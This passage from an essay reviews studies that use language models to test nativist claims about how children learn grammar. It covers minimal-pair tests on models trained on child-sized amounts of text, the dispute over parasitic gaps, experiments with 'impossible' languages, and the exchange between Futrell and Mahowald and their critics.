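To test whether a model knows grammar, researchers use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the point of grammar at issue, and count how often the model gives the grammatical one the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The sentences have to be matched this closely because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are. In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, the linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald show that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, gives "Snails died the old" about 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired" because its words are more common.

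Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, used such pairs to test four constructions that nativists often cite:

- **Questions** with two auxiliary verbs, like the one about the tall man.
- **Reflexives.** "The boy said the girl likes herself" is correct, but "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not, even though the sentence contains a boy.
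- **Islands**, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- **"Wanna".** People say "When do you wanna laugh?", but they don't shorten "Who do you want to laugh?" to "Who do you wanna laugh?"

They trained small transformers from scratch on 10, 30 and 50 million words, a range that covers most estimates of how many words a five-year-old has heard, and also on 100 million. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets came from speech, including speech to children and film subtitles, and the rest was mostly simple written English. In the main experiment, they removed the sentences that would teach the rules directly before training, so that a model could learn the rules only from other kinds of sentence. The sentences that settle the rule for questions were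 already rare, making up about 0.22% of the text.

The table sets the transformers' scores beside children's accuracy in earlier experiments. The 100-million-word text still contained the direct evidence.

| Construction | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 38% (age 3 to 4½), 80% (4½ to 6) |
| Reflexives | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 57.5% (4 to 4½), 89.4% (6 to 6½) |
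| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 67% (3), 78% (4), for one type |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | no comparable figures |

After training on only 10 million words, the models scored above chance on all four constructions. Yang and colleagues conclude that inborn syntax is not the only possible way to learn such rules. The evidence from questions is poor, though, because the score was 55.7%, barely better than guessing, and it fell as the training text grew. The researchers also trained a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the four words before it and cannot represent a clause. After the same 10 million words, it scored 60.7% on questions and 77.4% on "wanna", so a model can do as well as the transformer on both without representing the structural rule. Reflexives provide better evidence, since after 50 million words the transformer scored 65.1% and the simpler model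 43.1%.

The children had to produce sentences or act out what they heard, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the models', but the trends differ. Children's scores on questions rose from 38% to 80% in about a year and a half, while the transformer did not improve between 10 and 50 million words of training text. Far more text does help. GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on questions, and the much newer GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every type of sentence in the test.

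Yang and colleagues then tried three ways of giving models a head start. They trained some on nested brackets before any English, made others attend more to words that are close together in the sentence's grammatical structure, and had others give more weight to recent words at first, to imitate a small child's short memory. The second method did best on general tests of grammar and also helped with questions and reflexives, but no method helped consistently with all four constructions. So nativists can't claim that building in some grammatical structure, at least in this form, is enough to close the gap.

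Other studies that trained models on child-sized amounts of text have had similar results. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared several of them in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*. On a widely used general test of grammar, the best model scored 81% with 10 million words of training text and 86% with 100 million, while individual adults score close to 90%. The shortfall is larger on the constructions that nativists cite. Surprisingly, GPT-2 models did equally well on the general test whether they had learned from transcripts of conversations with children or from Wikipedia.

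Even these scores may overstate the models' ability, because developers usually run the training text through a model several times. In ten passes over 100 million words, a model processes a billion words, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The organisers of the main competition for such models reply that people can go on learning from sentences they remember, but Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers give no evidence for this. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), argues more broadly that the conditions under which networks and children learn are poorly matched.

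### The dispute over parasitic gaps

Nativists can also look for a construction so rare that even a model trained on plenty of text fails to learn it. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2022), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, reasoned that networks can help determine what the evidence in a text supports, which linguists had found very hard to judge. If people know a rule and a network can't learn it from the text, perhaps the text doesn't contain enough evidence for it.

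One of their constructions was the parasitic gap, in which a single question word fills two empty places. An example is "I know who John's talking to is about to annoy soon", where "who" is both the person John talks to and the person his talking will annoy. After "annoy", a model that has learned the construction should give "soon" a higher probability than "you", because "you" would fill a place that has to stay empty. GPT-2 did so in only 5.6% of 8,064 cases. On a more lenient measure, which required only that the empty place be more likely in a sentence with "who" than in one with "that", it succeeded in 68.8%.

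Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, blamed the test sentences. "John's talking to" can also mean "John is talking to", which misleads the reader. When they removed such sentences, GPT-2's scores rose only to 7.0% and 72.9%. They then had a newer language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write simpler examples, such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", and the scores rose to 60% and 80%.

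The new set had only ten items, so 60% means six right answers. The ambiguity explains little of the original failure, since removing it barely changed the stricter score. But the jump suggests that Lan and colleagues were partly measuring how hard their sentences were. Even a clear success would tell us little about how children learn, since GPT-2 was trained on far more text than a child encounters.

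For Summerfield, these results support the claim that a general learner can pick up some grammar from about as much language as a child gets, but not yet the stronger claim that it could pick up everything children learn. The results are weakest on questions, the nativists' standard example. But a network's failure doesn't prove that grammar is inborn, because a small transformer also lacks a child's senses, conversations and improving memory.

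### Languages no human speaks

In a 2023 article in *The New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". If so, the programs' success with English would explain little. Futrell and Mahowald compare this argument to a complaint about Ptolemy's astronomy, which described the planets' paths with circles on top of circles. Enough circles can match any path, so matching the real ones doesn't explain why planets move as they do.

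An impossible language is an artificial one whose rules are unlike those of any known human language. Linguists don't agree on exactly where the boundary lies, but a common example is a rule that depends on counting words. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, made such a language out of English as follows:

1. Take an ordinary sentence: "He cleans his very messy bookshelf."
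2. Remove the ending that shows the verb is singular: "He clean his very messy bookshelf."
3. For the comparison language, put a marker S directly after the verb: "He clean S his very messy bookshelf."
4. For the impossible language, count four words after the verb and put the marker there: "He clean his very messy bookshelf S."

Plural verbs get the marker P instead. Both languages contain the same words and markers, so any difference in how well a model learns them comes from the position of the marker. Kallini and colleagues also reversed sentences, or parts of them, and shuffled words in several ways. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch five times on each language, with different random starting points. The models consistently predicted ordinary English better than the shuffled versions, and the comparison languages better than the reversed and counting ones, though some differences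 were small. They learned where to expect the marker in the counting language, but less well than when it came directly after the verb.

Kallini and colleagues suggest that the models have a bias towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. Predicting each word from the ones before it would produce such a bias, and people also process speech one word at a time. If so, something not specific to language could partly explain why human languages look the way they do.

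Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later measured the size of these differences in larger models as well, in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. They used perplexity, the exponential of a model's average prediction error. A perplexity of 20 represents the same uncertainty as choosing among 20 equally likely options. The table gives the increase in perplexity over the matching comparison language, for GPT-2 and for a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights.

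| Altered English | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | +83.9% | +39.3% |
| A fixed reordering for each sentence length | +58.3% | +17.0% |
| Marker four words after the verb | +32.9% | +1.2% |
| Reversed from a random point onwards | +9.9% | +2.9% |
| Whole sentence reversed | +1.1% | not reported |

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, object that the results for the two hardest languages prove nothing. The first puts words in random order, so it has no structure to learn. The second has a different word order for each sentence length, so the model has to learn many random languages at once, which would be harder for any learner. They also argue that success with impossible languages is more informative than failure. Every learner that does well on some data must do badly on other data, so failure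 with some strange languages is no surprise. But if a model learns even a few impossible languages as easily as English, it isn't learning as a human does.

Bowers and Mitchell say that the difficult languages are just more complex. They are right about the shuffled languages. The counting language is a better case against them, because it has a single simple rule and was still much harder for GPT-2 to learn. But if complexity alone makes counting rules hard for a network, it may also make them hard for a child, without any inborn grammar.

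Reversed English, which models learn most easily, is a less useful test than it looks. The probability of a three-word sentence comes out the same whichever end one starts from:

P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b) = P(c) × P(b | c) × P(a | b, c)

A perfect predictor would therefore do equally well in both directions. Reversal also keeps the words of each phrase together, so it is less obvious that people couldn't learn a reversed language, although pronouns would often come before the names they refer to.

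### Does the preference hold up?

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They altered each language in six ways and trained GPT-2 on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia each time. The real language was easier for GPT-2 to learn in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. It was easier in eight cases out of nine when they swapped neighbouring words. But the altered version was easier in seven out of nine when they reversed whole sentences, or only exchanged the first and third words.

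This is the strongest evidence against Kallini and colleagues, but it isn't conclusive. Counting comparisons gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and in most of these comparisons the two learning curves nearly coincided. Ziv and colleagues also used different tokenization and training settings, which they admit could have affected the results. They reply, reasonably, that a real preference for human languages should not disappear when the settings change. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), another study across several languages, GPT-2 generally learned real languages better, but it also did better on some word orders that no known language has.

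In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) tried a different counting rule, which puts "not" at the start of a sentence with an even number of words and at the end of one with an odd number. On 10,000 simple sentences, GPT-2's final prediction error was 0.83 for ordinary English, 1.63 for the counting language and 1.81 for reversed English. On a larger and more varied text, its error was slightly lower for the counting language (2.73) than for English (2.81), and highest for reversed English (3.54). An older type of network, the LSTM, did about equally well on all three. Wang and Ma trained each model only once per language, so chance may explain some of these differences. Their result for reversed English also conflicts with the other studies.

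The large models in Jia and colleagues' study came closest to Chomsky's prediction, since the difference almost disappeared for the counting language. But Qwen2.5 had learned from trillions of tokens of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained it further on altered English. It could use the English it had learned to interpret the altered version, so the result is weak evidence of what a new learner would find easy.

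None of this contradicts Summerfield's claim that a learner can get the rules of a language from data. Learning reversed English from data would be an example of it. But it does make it harder to infer how children learn from how models learn. If children would reject a counting rule that a model accepts, they have some bias that the model lacks. That bias could be part of the predisposition Summerfield grants, and the experiments can't yet show whether it is specific to grammar or comes from general limits such as memory.

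### The exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

Bowers and Mitchell wrote their objection as a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published in 2026 with commentaries and a response. Futrell and Mahowald think that linguistic theory still gives the best account of what speakers know, but that models show how a very different kind of system can learn and represent grammar. They also recall how confident some nativists had been. As late as 2015, a review article co-written by Chomsky claimed that statistical methods could not tell "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the ungrammatical "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" unless someone built in certain formal structures.

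Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, reject the middle position and call the models "useless for linguistics". In their view, an LLM calculates probabilities for strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. They point to brain-imaging experiments in which a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to rules based on word order and rules based on phrases. They add that a brain runs on about 20 watts, while one AI company's data centre in Memphis needs 70 million watts. This difference in efficiency has no bearing on whether grammar is inborn.

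In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald reply that learning from strings does not limit a system to representing strings. Children learn from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they know only sound patterns. Whether a network represents hierarchy has to be investigated, and researchers have found evidence that it does, partly by changing a model's internal states and watching how its output changes. The training task also matters. When one team trained networks to turn statements into questions, the networks learned the wrong rule, based on word order. Another team used the same sentences with a more realistic task, and its networks learned the structural rule. This answers the claim that networks *cannot* learn structure. But most such successes with questions come from artificial text, and Yang and colleagues' transformers stayed close to chance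 when trained on an amount of natural text comparable to what a child hears.

Other critics focus on how children develop. Bolhuis and colleagues say that children go through stages of using structures that the adults around them never use, and that nothing similar happens in a model. If children do produce such structures, copying can't explain them, though general learning abilities might also lead children to generalise wrongly for a while. Katherine Howitt and Jeffrey Lidz also discuss the course of learning in their commentary, and they accuse Futrell and Mahowald of siding with those who think LLMs make linguistic theory unnecessary. Futrell and Mahowald deny this, and propose studying how models change during training instead of treating the present differences as final. That is a sensible research plan, but testing Summerfield's claim about how people learn grammar requires models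 that learn it as children do, and no one has built one yet.
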